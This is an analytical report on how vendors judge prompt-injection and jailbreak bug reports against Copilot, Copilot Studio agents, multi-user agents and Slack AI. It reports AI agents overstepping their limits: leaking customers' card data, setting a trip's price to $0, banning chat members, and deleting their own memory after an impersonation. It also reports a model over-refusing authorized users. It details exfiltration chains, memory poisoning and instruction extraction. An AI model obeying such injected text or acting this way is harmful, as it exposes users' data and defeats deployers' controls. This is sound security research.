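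Now suppose the researcher puts the same text into a link and sends it to another Copilot user. When that person clicks, Copilot runs the text with their permissions and sends their data to the researcher's server. The weakness in the safeguard is the same, but the report now meets both conditions of the test because there is a victim and the attacker has data they had no right to see.

Self-XSS can become an attack on someone else in the same way. Some websites repeat a visitor's search term on the results page without making it safe to display. A visitor who types a script into the search box runs it only in their own browser, so most bug bounties would reject a report of it. If the site also accepts the search term from the web address, an attacker can send someone a link that runs the script in that person's browser. Web security specialists call this reflected XSS and treat it as an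 ordinary vulnerability. HackerOne's default rule takes this change into account.

Reflected XSS is easier to fix, though, because a search term should never run as a script and the website can always display it as plain text. An assistant is supposed to follow the prompt in the box, so the vendor has to control something else, such as whether a link can submit a prompt without confirmation or where the assistant can send data afterwards.

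What the victim does in the attack also affects how a vendor might judge it. The last column below is an interpretation of the vendors' rules.

| How the text reaches the assistant | What the victim does | Closest case in web security | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher types it | Nothing, as there is no victim | Self-XSS on one's own screen | Declined |
| A stranger persuades the victim to paste it | Pastes and submits the text | Self-XSS through a fraudster | Uncertain |
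| A link fills in the box | Clicks, then presses Enter | Between self-XSS and reflected XSS | Uncertain |
| A link submits it automatically | Clicks | Reflected XSS | Accepted, if data leaks |

Varonis has given differing accounts of whether a Copilot link runs its prompt automatically. In January 2026, its researcher Dolev Taler said in Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) that the task ran as soon as the user clicked. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the usual prompt setting in a Copilot link only fills in the input box, and a second, undocumented setting is needed to run the prompt. Microsoft may have changed the feature between the two investigations, but Varonis does not explain the difference.

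If a link only fills in the prompt box, the victim can read the prompt before sending it. People who expect a harmless question may press Enter without reading it, but the vendor still has some basis for arguing that the user agreed.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Varonis reported three attacks of this kind on Microsoft's assistants. In each, the attacker wrote the prompt and the victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address.

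| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Consumer Copilot |
| Who wrote the hostile text | An attacker | An attacker | An attacker |
| Whose session | The victim's | The victim's | The victim's |
| Who suffers harm | The victim | The victim and their employer | The victim |
| Data within reach | Name, location, recent files, past conversations | Work mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Connected Gmail, Drive, Calendar and OneDrive, chats, memory |
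| Which boundary | Between outsiders and the victim's account | Between outsiders and everything the employee can read | Between outsiders and the victim's connected accounts |
| Clicks | One | One | One |
| Microsoft's decision | Fixed, with no public severity rating found | Fixed, rated Critical | Fixed, rated Critical |
| Time to repair | 135 days | Unknown | About eight months |

After the victim clicked the link in Reprompt, the attacker's server could use Copilot's earlier answers to send it further instructions. If those answers showed that the victim worked in a particular industry, for instance, the attacker could ask about that next. The theft continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker was taking, because the later instructions were not in it.

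According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported Reprompt on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026. The flaw had no CVE identifier, according to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*. Microsoft fixed the flaw, so the missing identifier doesn't mean it rejected the report, but the omission makes it harder to tell how the company classified the flaw.

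Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis later found that a link could also submit a prompt to Enterprise Search, the part of that product that searches a company's mail and files. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the researchers say they were surprised this worked because they expected extra protections in a business product.

SearchLeak got around two further defenses. Microsoft converted web code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. While the answer was still appearing, the victim's browser could load an image whose address contained stolen data. Microsoft also restricted which sites the page could load images from, but it allowed Bing. Bing's image search fetches images from addresses that users give it, so Bing's servers delivered the data to the attacker. Tenable had used Bing in a different way to get data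 past ChatGPT's `url_safe` check.

An employee's Copilot can search whatever the employee can read, so the damage would depend on who clicked the link. An attacker might get salary records or acquisition plans from one employee and little more than some email subject lines from another. Even a subject line can be valuable if it contains a login code.

Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak, so it is unclear how long Microsoft took to fix it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the flaw's CVE identifier was reserved on April 30, 2026, and published on June 4. Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw by then, according to its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The fix may have taken longer than the 35 days between these dates, because an identifier can be reserved weeks after a flaw is reported. CoSnitch's identifier was reserved on January 21,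 2026, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026), at least three weeks after Varonis reported that flaw.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, while Microsoft was still working on Reprompt, and Microsoft released the patches on August 18, 2026. The attack could reach services outside Microsoft that the victim had connected to Copilot. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password from a connected Gmail account. Google's permission checks worked as intended, because the user had allowed Copilot to read the mail. Copilot was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, because it used the user's permission to carry out the attacker's request.

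Microsoft credits three people with finding CoSnitch, including one of its own employees. It did not explain in its advisory why the repair took so long. The attack combined several weaknesses, and Microsoft may have wanted to fix them without breaking the links and connections that customers use.

### What the severity ratings measure

Microsoft rated CoSnitch Critical. As with SearchLeak, this is higher than its severity table suggests. Microsoft does not seem to rate every Copilot flaw that requires user interaction this highly. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required user interaction, and Microsoft rated it Important.

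The CVSS scores do not explain the difference. The flaw rated Important scored 7.1, while Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave SearchLeak 7.5. CoSnitch scored 8.8, partly because Microsoft assumed that an attacker could also seriously damage the service's integrity and availability, whereas for SearchLeak it counted only the loss of confidentiality.

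Microsoft may have raised the severity because one click could expose so much data, but it hasn't said so. The number of clicks is an imperfect measure of how easy an attack is. EchoLeak needed no click, but the victim had to ask Copilot something that brought up the attacker's email. Reprompt needed only a click, with no typing into Copilot. If the victim rarely uses Copilot, an attacker might find it easier to get that click than to wait for the right question.

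### Buttons that plant recommendations

The same kind of link can change what an assistant remembers. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Most of the prompts were behind website buttons labeled "Summarize with AI" or similar. A reader who clicked one would get a summary, but the hidden prompt also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

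The companies worked in fields such as health, finance, law and marketing, and one sold security products. Microsoft found no criminal groups among them. Some of the prompts contained whole passages of advertising. Free tools for creating these links were already available, and their makers promoted them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. The results varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported in Copilot. The study includes no estimate of how many people clicked the buttons or received worse advice. Its most serious example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation, is hypothetical.

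This attack still resembles the others in that the company writes the hostile text and it runs in the session of the person who clicks. That person may later get biased advice, and competing companies may lose business. The attack meets the victim condition if the victim can be anyone other than the author of the text.

Whether a planted memory meets the boundary condition depends on how a vendor treats memory. A company may praise itself on its own website, where readers know who is speaking. If it plants that praise in an assistant's memory, the assistant may repeat it weeks later as if it were independent advice. By Chen's comparison, the company has gained something by changing a record in someone else's account, but it has not obtained any of that person's data.

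Microsoft's severity table supports two readings. The attack, which takes a click, should rate Important if saving a memory is a privileged action on the user's behalf, but it is a content-related issue if the memory only influences Copilot's output. In its work on CoSnitch, Varonis also showed that a web page could plant a lasting memory when the user asked for a summary. In one example, the page stored the claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. But Microsoft lists the impact of CoSnitch only as information disclosure, so the advisory does not show whether the change to memory would have counted as a vulnerability by itself.

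Google's context manipulation category seems to fit better, and OpenAI's safety program might cover the attack for the same reasons as Rehberger's planted memories.

The user's consent complicates the case further, because neither condition of the test directly covers whether the user knew what they were agreeing to. People click these buttons because they want a summary, and they get one. If the button said "Summarize this page and recommend us in future", anyone who clicked it would have agreed to both. Microsoft compares the hidden version to adware, software that displays unwanted advertising. The comparison seems fair, since in both cases the user accepts something useful without knowing what comes with it.

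Vendors also apply the test to one attack at a time, but the harm may come mostly from how many companies plant recommendations. One planted recommendation for an invoicing tool might do a user very little harm. If many companies planted them, people would have less reason to trust any recommendation from their assistant, but no single report would show that damage.

### Flaws that look harmless one at a time

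SearchLeak shows even more clearly than Tenable's findings how small flaws can combine into a complete attack. Varonis writes that each of SearchLeak's three weaknesses "might seem manageable" alone, and that the attack needed all of them. The table covers a hypothetical case in which three researchers reported the weaknesses separately. Its middle column is an interpretation.

| Weakness | What a separate report might show | What it adds to SearchLeak |
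|---|---|---|
| A link can submit a prompt | Copilot answers a question the user did not ask, on the user's own screen | A way into someone else's session |
| The browser loads images before Copilot's answer is made safe | A researcher's own answer briefly displays an image | A request that can carry data |
| Bing opens addresses that users supply | Bing fetches a picture from the researcher's server | A route to the attacker |

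Under the test, Microsoft could reasonably decline the first two. It might be more likely to accept the third, because web security specialists already recognize it as a type of flaw, but by itself it exposes nothing from the victim's mailbox. If Microsoft had declined all three, it would have followed its rules each time, and an attacker could still have stolen an employee's mail.

In CoSnitch, researchers asked Copilot why a prompt in a link could not run automatically, and kept questioning its explanations until it described an undocumented setting that let such prompts run automatically. A report of that conversation alone would probably have failed, because the researchers were in their own session and had obtained only technical details about the product. Copilot could also have invented the setting, so they had to build a link and test it. The link worked, which showed that an attacker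 could use the setting against other people.

Vendors can't treat every such fragment as a vulnerability. Most will never form part of an attack, and almost any feature that opens a web address could help someone steal data if enough other defenses failed. Asking researchers to demonstrate a complete attack spares staff many speculative reports and shows engineers which weaknesses matter in practice.

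But that policy gives researchers a reason to withhold a partial finding until they can complete the attack, since an early report may earn nothing and might prompt a fix that blocks the full attack. The flaw then stays unfixed for longer. A vendor could reduce this problem by crediting earlier reports when someone later completes the chain.

When reviewers assess a way of leaking data, they could also assume that an attacker has already injected a prompt. This assumption is realistic because David C doubts that developers can ever fully prevent injection. Chen's argument about administrators does not rule it out, because an attacker who controls a prompt still needs a way to get the victim's data out, and a flaw that provides one gives the attacker a new ability.

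The corresponding question for a self-jailbreak is whether someone could put the same text into another person's session. The reviewer would need to check links, emails, shared documents and web pages, and keep the report on file if none of them worked. If someone later found a new route, such as the prompt links in Enterprise Search, staff could test whether the old jailbreaks worked through it. This would take much less work than fixing every jailbreak as it arrived.

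## Agents offered to customers and colleagues

Varonis' attacks worked only if a victim clicked a link. A customer who attacks a shop's AI agent can type the hostile text into their own session, as in a self-jailbreak. They may still get other people's data, because the agent can read records that the customer can't.

Such an agent involves three parties. A platform vendor such as Microsoft provides the model and the tools for building the agent. The deployer, here the shop, builds the agent, connects it to data and decides who may use it, and the end user talks to it. In most of the attacks on Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT described above, the end user was the victim, but with a shop's agent the end user can be the attacker and the victim can be the shop or its other customers.

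### Whose permissions the agent uses

Researchers have tested this most publicly on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its maker. When makers connect an agent to a file store or a customer database, they choose whose account the agent signs in with.

With end-user credentials, the agent signs in as whoever is talking to it. Microsoft's documentation for administrators explains that the agent then can't do anything the user lacks permission to do. With maker-provided credentials, the agent signs in as the maker, whoever is asking. The end user's session then runs with the maker's permissions, so nobody is the prompter in the usual sense.

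Suppose a personnel manager builds an agent to answer questions about vacation days and connects it to a folder through her own account. If the folder also contains salary reviews, a colleague may get them by asking, without a jailbreak. The file store allows this because it checks the manager's permissions, not the colleague's. The agent is a confused deputy, like the assistant that opened a colleague's mailbox in case (c).

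Makers often have a good reason to use their own credentials. A shop's customers have no accounts on its internal systems, so the agent can't sign in as them. Other agents run in the background, for instance when an email arrives, with no user there to sign in. Microsoft warns administrators that blocking maker credentials will cause background agents to fail.

Microsoft (2026) lists maker credentials among ten common mistakes in building agents and describes them as a path to privilege escalation. Its opening example is a help desk agent that a member of the support team connects to a database of customer information. The team member then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

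### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes how researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and then attacked it from the position of a customer. They put invented names and card details into SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists within an organization. The agent could create, look up and change reservations, and it had a price list for extras such as a spa day.

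According to SecurityBrief, the researchers instructed the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. As far as Tenable's account shows, nothing outside the model enforced this rule.

When the researchers asked the agent what it could do, it refused to answer. They then worded the request as if it were part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed all its actions.

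Next, they asked for the details of reservations 23 to 25 and received card details for all three. Tenable had given the agent an action called "get item" instead of one called "get items", expecting customers to see only one reservation at a time. The agent used "get item" three times. The limit would have offered little protection anyway, because the action did not check who had made the booking, so even a single reservation could expose a stranger's card.

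Finally, the researchers had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed permission to edit reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, and the same permission also let it change the price.

The last two columns below are an interpretation.

| Result | Who would lose by it | Victim condition | Boundary condition |
|---|---|---|---|
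| A list of the agent's actions | Nobody directly | Fails | Fails, if a vendor treats the list like a system prompt |
| Card details from other reservations | The customers who made them | Holds | Holds |
| A trip for $0 | The travel company | Holds, if the deployer counts as a victim | Holds |

The leak of card details closely resembles a well-known website flaw called an insecure direct object reference, which can let customers read each other's orders by changing a number in the web address. In March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered a standard reward of up to $25,000 for a read-only flaw of this kind in its cloud products.

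The free trip is harder to classify under Microsoft's rules, which require an effect on users other than the attacker. The travel company would lose money if nobody noticed the price in time, but no other traveler would. A researcher could argue that the maker is also a user of Copilot Studio and that the agent changed the price with the maker's permissions. Tenable does not say whose credentials the agent used, but they were probably the maker's, because an outside customer would have no account on the company's SharePoint.

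The attacker crossed a boundary, even though only an instruction to the model protected the records. The boundary condition depends on what the customer had permission to see or change, and the company did not intend customers to read each other's card details or set their own prices. A vendor might object that the attacker crossed no boundary, because under Microsoft's criteria for Windows such an instruction would be defense in depth at most, but this means only that the boundary lacked a reliable check.

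### Zenity's customer-service agent

Tenable does not mention reporting its results to Microsoft, so there is no decision on the travel agent. Microsoft did decide on a similar attack by the security company Zenity.

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The first part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica. The agent monitored an inbox that anyone could email. When an email arrived, the agent checked a file listing the support representative for each account, looked up the customer in the company's Salesforce database and forwarded the request to the right representative.

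The researchers emailed instructions to the agent. It replied with the names of its data sources and then with a list of its tools, so they knew what to ask for next. In the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in July 2025, they had it send them the entire file of representatives. They then told it to fetch customer records from Salesforce, and it emailed them dozens. None of this required an employee to open a message or click anything.

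This attack has features of both direct and indirect injection. The attacker wrote to the agent as a customer would, but the agent received the text as an incoming email and acted on it in the background, outside any user's session. The agent presumably used its maker's credentials, since Microsoft says background agents can't run without them.

Zenity reported the flaw on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on April 24 and awarded $8,000 four days later. Zenity concluded from its tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for injected instructions, which blocked the original emails but would not stop every rewording. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* likewise warned that the fix covered only the attack as Zenity had described it.

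Another security company, Capsule Security, later attacked agents through forms that outsiders can fill in. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that the attacks worked against Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, and that both companies released patches. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the Microsoft flaw let an unauthenticated attacker view sensitive information. Microsoft classed it as command injection, a category that existed long before language models. CSO Online (2026) describes the Microsoft flaw as high-severity and reports that the other flaw, presumably Salesforce's, did not receive an identifier.

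| | Tenable's travel agent | Zenity's service agent | Capsule's attack on Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | A customer | A stranger, by email | A stranger, in a form |
| Whose session | The customer's | No user's, as the agent ran in the background | The deployer's agent processed the form |
| Who would suffer harm | Other customers and the travel company | The company and its customers | The company and the people in its records |
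| Which boundary | Between a customer's own booking and the company's other data and prices | Between outsiders and the customer database | Between outsiders and company data |
| Microsoft's decision | None known | Fixed, rated critical, paid $8,000 | Fixed, with a CVE identifier |

Zenity reported a general weakness in how Copilot Studio agents handle triggers, the events that start them. Every company with such an agent faced the same risk, and Microsoft could reduce it for all of them. A report that one travel company's agent reveals card details would more naturally go to that company. Microsoft could still have blamed the deployer for Zenity's attack, since Zenity itself advises makers to list the addresses that can start an agent and criticizes McKinsey for accepting email from anyone.

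### Who owns the flaw

During its hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in any "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation" from its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty. Read literally, this exclusion still allows reports about agents with a secure design. Microsoft and researchers might struggle to agree on which agents those are, since a successful attack is some evidence of an insecure design. Microsoft revised its list of exclusions on March 4, during the event, without specifying what had changed.

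That program closed on March 18. Copilot Studio belongs to a standing program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft's business applications and the tools for building them. As of March 2026, Microsoft excluded from it reports based on "user-created apps" or on a user's or administrator's misconfiguration. The rule on user-created apps is broader than the one from the hacking event because it doesn't require an insecure design. The consumer Copilot program has a similar exclusion for user-created content or applications.

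Microsoft says reports in these excluded categories "typically" earn nothing, but it also says that it reviews each case, and it may still pay under a separate standard policy. It is therefore unclear whether Zenity's report would earn a reward under the newer terms. If it did, the reward could be much larger than $8,000, since the standing program offers up to $30,000 for critical inference manipulation.

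The special awards in the standing program are a better guide to which boundaries Microsoft considers its own. Microsoft offers $20,000 for a flaw that exposes one organization's data to another. It has to keep its business customers' data separate because none of them can do so alone. It has no comparable award for a leak between two customers of the same travel company, whom it may not be able to tell apart.

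Microsoft also adds 20 percent to an award if someone who can't open a record in Dataverse, its database for business applications, gets it through another Power Platform service. An employee can gain the same access through an agent that uses its maker's credentials, but Microsoft can call that a misconfiguration because the maker configured the agent to allow it.

Google divides responsibility in a similar way for its cloud platform. In March 2025, its rules did not authorize researchers to test applications that customers had built there, although customers could authorize such tests themselves. But Google offered up to $3,133.70 for reports of products that were "insecure by default", including those with excessive default permissions. A researcher could earn this reward even if a customer had to accept the default before anyone could exploit it, as long as the fix involved a change to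 Google's code.

Google's AI program covers the Gemini apps, so it presumably also covers Gems, which are versions of Gemini that users set up with their own instructions. Someone who gets a Gem to ignore its instructions in their own session can't point to a victim. A report that a Gem gave its user another person's private files would have a much better chance of being accepted.

OpenAI lets users build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. OpenAI does not mention them in the announcement of its safety program. Its entry on third-party prompt injection is written for cases where the user is the victim. The entry fits only partly when a customer attacks a shop's GPT, because the user is then the attacker and the shop may be the victim.

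A report of a GPT that reveals a shop's private files seems better suited to OpenAI's security program, but that program probably doesn't cover the shop's own order database. The safety program rewards reports of an OpenAI agent that performs disallowed actions at scale on OpenAI's website, but it has no equivalent entry for a deployer's website.

### Permissions and defaults

Vendors have a good argument for leaving many of these flaws to deployers, who granted the access. Microsoft has no way to know that reservation 24 belongs to someone else, or that the travel company lets customers change their dates but not their prices. An agent with the same permissions could be safe if its only users were the company's booking staff. If Microsoft stopped all agents from reading several customers' records, it would break that legitimate use.

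The travel company, by contrast, can fix the agent without waiting for a better model. It could require customers to sign in and have ordinary software, rather than the model, restrict each lookup to the customer's own bookings. Tenable recommends that deployers let an agent edit only the fields it needs, even if they have to restructure their data.

Microsoft can also point to the warnings from Copilot Studio's security scan. "By default, agents are secure," its description of the scan says. Users have to sign in, and connections to other services use the end user's account. If a maker changes either setting, the scan displays a warning before the maker publishes the agent.

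Critics reply that the platform's defaults and design lead makers into these mistakes. In August 2024, Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* reported a claim by Zenity's Michael Bargury that no agents made with the service were secure by default. Microsoft fixed a problem that Zenity had reported, but PC Gamer noted that the fix did not help anyone whose bot predated it. A company might therefore have kept using an insecure bot without choosing an unsafe setting.

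The newer defaults are stricter, though Microsoft describes them inconsistently. In its list of common mistakes, Microsoft says makers might use their own credentials because this "is the default setting of certain tools", but in the same entry it says Copilot Studio's tools use end-user credentials by default. The two statements may refer to different tools, but a maker could easily misunderstand them.

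Administrators can block maker credentials altogether, but unless they do, Microsoft lets makers use both kinds of credentials. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by the IT company Itelio, the general release date for this control is August 25, 2026, more than a year after Microsoft fixed the flaw Zenity found. A stricter default would be safer for agents that employees use, but it would stop background agents from working.

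Tenable's researchers chose to put card details where their travel agent could read them and to let it edit entire reservations, so default settings explain little about the result. Using end-user credentials would not have solved the problem, because the travelers had no accounts on the company's SharePoint. Ynet's *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called the result a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributed it to the agent's handling of instructions and its broad editing rights, not to the platform's code, which seems closer to the truth.

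Microsoft has more responsibility for the kind of agent that Zenity copied. A maker can't protect a background agent by running it on end-user credentials, and Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent as an example for other companies. The maker could still have restricted who could email the agent, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

Microsoft's argument about warnings is also weaker because it offers Copilot Studio to employees who have never written software. Some of them may believe that telling an agent to check a customer's identity works as well as a permission check, and a warning about credentials does not correct that belief. Organizations can reduce the risk by having a more experienced person review each agent before its maker publishes it, and Office 365 IT Pros recommends limiting who may build agents.

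### The same prompt in a private chat and a shop

Suppose someone asks an ordinary chatbot to play a travel clerk who must never give discounts, then talks it into setting a trip's price to $0. The chatbot breaks the rule, but the only result is a sentence on the user's screen. If the user asks for reservations 23 to 25, the chatbot can only make them up. The same person could send the same prompts to the travel company's agent, which might run on the same model.

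| | Private chat | Travel company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | The user | The same person, now a customer |
| Whose session | The user's | The customer's |
| Who suffers harm | Nobody | The company, and other customers if their card details leak |
| Which boundary | None | Customers may not set prices or read other bookings |
| Likely decision by the vendor | Not a vulnerability | Left to the deployer, unless many agents share the flaw |

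A reviewer who sees only the private chat would be right to reject the report, but Microsoft could use the prompt to test the filter it apparently added after Zenity's report. The travel company would still have to remove the agent's permission to edit prices, because a customer might find wording that gets past the filter.

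## Shared workspaces, group chats and agents with several users

Each customer of Tenable's travel agent talks to it in a separate session. But if a team adds an agent to a group channel, several people write in the same session and read the same replies. "The prompter's own session" then belongs to several people, and a member who jailbreaks the agent changes what the others receive.

### The single-user assumption

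When vendors exclude self-jailbreaks, they assume one person writes the prompts, supplies the permissions and reads the answers. In a shared session, one member may write the hostile text, the agent may open a file using a second member's account, and a third member may act on the answer. A reviewer therefore can't reject a report just because the researcher typed the hostile text into a session they belonged to.

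Developers train models on the same assumption. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training data normally put every instruction under a single "user" role. The interfaces the researchers tested had no separate roles for different people, so they had to combine everyone's messages under that role and label each one with its author. The model reads these labels as part of the message text, so a member could type a colleague's label into their own message, and the model might attribute the message to that colleague unless the surrounding software prevents this.

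*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this training can accidentally lead an agent that serves several people in one context to put one person's data into another's answer. This can happen even if nobody writes anything hostile, because the agent has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom.

How much one member can affect the others depends on what they share. In a shared conversation, one member's instruction stays in the model's context when it answers another member. If the assistant searches a shared index of documents, any member who can add a document can add text to the model's context when someone else asks a question. If an agent uses shared credentials, such as its maker's account, it may do things for one member that only another is allowed to do.

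A shared memory carries the effect of one user's input into later conversations. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers had two weeks to attack agents that ran on the open-source software OpenClaw and took part in Discord group chats. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including other researchers.

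False memories in a ChatGPT account affect only its owner. In this study, one participant's text led the agent to exclude others who had never seen it. The researchers did not estimate how often such attacks succeed, because they were looking for examples of failure and had given the agents very broad permissions.

### Five colleagues and a payroll file

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dmitri and Emma share an agent in a team channel. Their company has three confidential files. Only Ana and Ben may open the payroll file, only Carla may open a client contract, and none of the five may open the board minutes. The company therefore allows three of the 15 possible combinations of a person and a file.

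The agent could act with the permissions of whoever is speaking. It could also use everyone's combined permissions, for instance if each member has connected an account and the agent tries them until one works. Or it could have its own service account.

| The agent acts with | Combinations it makes possible | Of these, unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's permissions | 3 | 0 |
| The union of all five members' permissions | 10 | 7 |
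| A service account that can open all three files | 15 | 12 |
| A service account that can open none of them | 0 | 0 |

The last arrangement is safe, but Ana, Ben and Carla can't use the agent for files they are allowed to read.

Now suppose Dmitri tells the agent that the head of personnel has approved his request to see everyone's salary. The decisions in the last row are an interpretation of the vendors' rules.

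| | Speaker's permissions | Union of all five | Service account with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | Dmitri | Dmitri | Dmitri |
| Whose session | The team's | The team's | The team's |
| Who suffers harm | Nobody | The employees on the payroll | The employees on the payroll |
| Which boundary | None, as the file server refuses | Between Dmitri and the payroll file | Between Dmitri and the payroll file |
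| Likely decision | Declined, like a self-jailbreak | Accepted, if the vendor designed the agent this way | Left to the deployer, unless the vendor promised to check who is asking |

Dmitri's words are the same in all three columns, so a reviewer who saw only a screenshot of the model agreeing to help him could not tell which column applied.

A company might try to make the service account safer by telling the model to discuss salaries only with Ana and Ben. Yang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a model controlled access to confidential information such as a salary database. Some people were authorized to use it, and others tried to get in by falsely claiming authorization or by role-playing. They scored each model out of 100 for privacy (keeping information from unauthorized people) and for utility (still helping authorized ones).

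OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it withheld many answers from people entitled to them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but scored 91.1 for privacy. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9. Longer conversations made leaks more likely in several models. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

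The test used synthetic people and records, and the scores will probably change with newer models. But a file server that checks accounts would make neither kind of mistake if its permissions were set correctly. Yang and colleagues recommend authorization checks outside the model.

Using the speaker's permissions is the safest of the useful arrangements, but the software must be able to identify the speaker. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the deception in the original channel because the researcher's user ID had stayed the same. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash accepted them as the owner and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. Software could have compared the user ID with the owner's every time instead of leaving the check to the model.

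The speaker's permissions also don't determine who reads the answer. If Ana asks about salaries in the team channel, the file server correctly lets the agent open the payroll, and the agent then shows it to Carla, Dmitri and Emma. *Harness-MU* (2026) defines a rule that the agent must reject any action that would reveal information to someone who isn't allowed to see it, however useful the action is to the rest of the group. The agent could then give Ana the salaries in a private message but not in the channel.

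Even then, Dmitri could get the payroll by posting an instruction in the channel and waiting for Ana to ask the agent something in private. If the agent still has his message in its context, it might read the payroll with Ana's permissions and send it to him. David C's rule would prevent this by lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text in its context. But with text from all five members in the context, the agent couldn't open any files, because there are none that all five are allowed to read.

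Connections between agents create a similar problem. *GreyZone* (2026) tested a workplace system in which an agent called Morty served ordinary members of a group, while a private agent called Meeseeks held a managers-only memo about a company acquisition. An ordinary member could not find or contact Meeseeks, but Morty could. Morty refused the member's first request for the memo. By the fourth round, it accepted a false claim of authorization, asked Meeseeks for the information and posted it in the group. Morty did not pass on the question of whether the member was allowed to see it. In the payroll example, a service account without access to the files is therefore safe only if the agent can't ask another agent that has access.

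### Slack AI

In August 2024, Slack, a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, had to assess an attack like the one Dmitri could carry out. Its Slack AI feature answers questions by searching a company's messages. It uses the permissions of the person asking, so it can draw on that person's private channels and on every public channel in the workspace, including ones the person has never joined.

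PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how a colleague could exploit this combination. A developer saves an access key in a private channel with no other members. The colleague creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts an instruction for the model there. When asked for the key, the model is to reply with an error message and a link labeled "click here to reauthenticate", and to put the key in the link's address.

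When the developer later asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both messages and follows the attacker's instruction. The developer clicks the link, and the attacker's server records the key. The attacker never gains access to the private channel and doesn't need to know what is in it.

The developer would have had trouble tracing the attack. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the developer's own channel. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either.

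PromptArmor also demonstrated a phishing version of the attack. When a user asked for a summary of messages from a particular person, such as their manager, Slack AI displayed the attacker's false login link. This time it cited the attacker's channel.

| | Stolen access key | False login link |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | Another member of the workspace | Another member of the workspace |
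| Whose session | The user's | The user's |
| Who suffers harm | The user, who loses the key | The user, if the link deceives them |
| Which boundary | Between the user's private channel and other members | None until the user gives something away |
| Slack's decision | First "intended behavior", then a patch | No separate decision known |

PromptArmor reported the attack on August 14. Slack asked questions on the next two days, and PromptArmor sent more videos and explanations. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information requested in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel and that any workspace member can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior."

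Slack's reply was correct about public channels. If the key in that video was public, the video didn't show a theft of private data, and Slack had some reason to ask for more. But Slack addressed whether a user should be able to find the attacker's message, while the attack depended on what the model did after finding it. PromptArmor's published demonstration also used a key from a private channel.

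The developer was allowed to read both messages, so no permission check failed. The theft still meets both conditions of the test. It would probably rate Important under Microsoft's severity table because it needs a click.

PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". It reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Slack did not explain what the patch changed or why it had reconsidered. Publication may have added pressure or made the attack clearer.

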